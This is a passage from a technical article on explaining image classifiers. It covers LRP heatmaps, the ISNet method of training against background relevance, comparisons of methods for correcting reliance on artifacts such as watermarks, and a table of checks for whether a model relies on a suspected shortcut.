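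The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself, which a developer with an unknown artifact cannot do. The mass score was highest when they squared the relevances to combine the colour channels. If one object pixel has a relevance of 3 and one background pixel has 1, the object's share is 75 per cent before squaring and 90 per cent after. The 4 per cent of relevance on the background is therefore not a suitable standard for ordinary heatmaps. Wojciech Samek, who co-created the benchmark, also co-developed LRP, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. The data and code are public, so others can check the comparison.

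Arras and colleagues regard the results as evidence against the finding that positive-only heatmaps do not depend on the later layers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a heatmap could change with the question even if it did not depend on the final layers. In this network, the question joins the image features after the fourth convolutional layer, so it changes the activations that LRP uses to propagate relevance back to the image.

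The benchmark's main limitation for studying artifacts is its plain grey surface. It tests whether LRP highlights a dull background that is useless for classification. It doesn't test this for conspicuous but useless watermarks, which the watermark study suggests LRP often highlights. The benchmark also contains no shortcut for LRP to discover. Even in this benchmark, the relevant pixels are not perfectly known, because the network may use an object's shadow, which lies outside the mask. *XAI-TRIS* takes a similar approach with one linear and three non-linear classification problems, whose important features are known by design.

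### Training against the heatmap

If relevance on the background reflects reliance, then training a network to reduce that relevance should make its output less dependent on the background. Bassi and colleagues tested this with a network they call ISNet. During training, the software computes LRP heatmaps and adds a penalty for relevance outside the object:

$$L = (1-P)\,L_{\text{class}} + P\,(w_1 L_{\text{background}} + w_2 L_{\text{foreground}})$$

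The first term rewards correct classification, and *P* sets the balance. To compute the background term, the software divides the absolute relevances by their average on the object. It then combines the values outside the object into one number *r*, giving extra weight to the strongest pixels so that a small artifact still raises *r* when the background is large. At the usual setting the penalty is ln(1 + *r*), which is 0.69 when *r* = 1 and 0.10 when *r* = 0.1. The foreground term keeps the relevance on the object from vanishing or exploding.

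The heatmaps use the epsilon rule, with the box rule for pixels. The penalty applies to every class, because a tag can also lead the network to choose "horse" by counting against "car". Training requires a mask of the object in each picture, but the finished network runs without masks or LRP.

The table gives average F1-scores from the experiments with planted shapes. GAIN is a similar method that trains on Grad-CAM heatmaps. The third row uses ISNet's penalty with gradient times input instead of LRP.

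| Network | Dogs: same shapes | None | Swapped | X-rays: same shapes | None | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GAIN | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

ISNet's scores hardly changed when the shapes were removed or paired with the wrong class, so it was not relying on them. On the dog images, it did as well as a network trained without the shapes.

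The researchers then trained networks on real X-rays from mixed sources, without planted shapes, and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals and cities, where the background was no longer a useful clue. For distinguishing COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, ISNet's F1-score was 0.773, against 0.546 for an ordinary DenseNet and 0.645 for a system that first cut out the lungs. For tuberculosis, the scores were 0.738, 0.566 and 0.576, in the same order. On tuberculosis X-rays from the original sources, where the background was still a useful clue, ISNet scored slightly lower than the ordinary network, at 0.974 against more than 0.985.

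The experiments with planted shapes are the best evidence that relevance and reliance are connected, because only the shapes differed between the tests. If LRP's background relevance had nothing to do with reliance, reducing it would not have made the networks ignore the shapes. The results from new hospitals are better for measuring usefulness than for isolating the cause, because the equipment and patients also differed.

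Removing background relevance removed these networks' reliance on the background, but a network without such training can still have high relevance on a watermark without having learned a shortcut. Other ways of cleaning a heatmap work less well. GAIN continued to rely on the shapes, and Bassi and colleagues explain that it can learn to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps that misleadingly show a clean background. However, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* reports that GAIN did reduce the problem in a later experiment with dogs. In the skin-lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues, a network trained to have little attribution on coloured patches still relied on them.

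Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, trained vision transformers to place relevance on meaningful parts of an object, such as a bird's beak and wings. Without a second objective that preserved the original predictions, the heatmaps closely matched the masks of those parts, but accuracy dropped severely. A clean heatmap is no longer independent evidence once a network has been trained to produce it, so the edits and swaps have to be repeated on the corrected network.

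### How well do corrections work?

Correcting a model can test a suspicion, as an edit can. If suppressing the suspected feature improves accuracy on pictures that break the correlation, the model had probably relied on it. If accuracy doesn't improve, either the suspicion was wrong or the correction failed, so it matters how often corrections fail.

In their April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared five methods on the small, imbalanced datasets where SpRAy had struggled:

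- P-ClArC suppresses the artifact's direction in the network's activations.
- RR-ClArC continues the training with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of pictures the network handles worst.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers from each group.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactuals and asks a teacher, either an expert or a second model, whether the class has really changed. If only the watermark changed, the picture joins the training set with its original label.

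The tests used two versions of every dataset, one with the misleading feature spread symmetrically over the classes and one with it spread asymmetrically. The first four methods require labels showing which images contain the feature, so each ran twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

The methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD is also the only one of the five that can work when no training picture breaks the correlation. By contrast, in Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds experiments, DFR reached 90.7 per cent in the worst group when the two small groups were available, but only 15.1 per cent when they weren't.

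Besides the poor labels from SpRAy, the small groups made it hard to choose between corrected models, because the validation sets contained so few pictures that break the correlation between artifact and class. With ten such pictures and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a useless correction can easily look better than a good one. CFKD partly avoids this problem. The share of its counterfactuals in which the class really changed should rise as the model stops using the artifact, and measuring that share requires no such pictures.

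A failed correction is poor evidence that a model never relied on the artifact. A successful correction is better evidence that it did, particularly if the same training without the correction brings no improvement.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest checks need only the existing pictures and the trained model, and a clear positive result can settle whether the model relies on an artifact. If inserting a tag makes the model classify many car pictures as "horse" and inserting control text does not, the model relies on the tag, and the later checks only measure how much harm this does. A negative result is weaker evidence, so it makes sense to run the later checks too when mistakes would be serious.

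| Check | What it requires | Result that counts against the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Count the artifact in each class | Labels for the artifact | It is equally common in every class, alone and in combination with other features |
| Explain rival classes | One backward pass per class | The artifact is just as red for all of them, so the heatmap is not evidence about one class |
| Compare accuracy on existing pictures | Enough pictures with and without the artifact | Accuracy is the same within each class |
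| Remove the artifact | Editing, with several control edits and fills | The score falls no more than after the controls |
| Insert it into other classes | Editing, with a control mark | Scores change no more than with the control |
| Swap backgrounds | Masks and a way to fill the holes | Objects score the same on their usual background and on others |
| Test on a new source | New labelled pictures | Accuracy holds up where the artifact is absent |
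| Retrain without the correlation | Several training runs per version | Both versions respond alike to the edits |
| Correct the model and repeat the edits | Masks or artifact labels, and usually more training | The original model responds to the edits no more than the corrected one |
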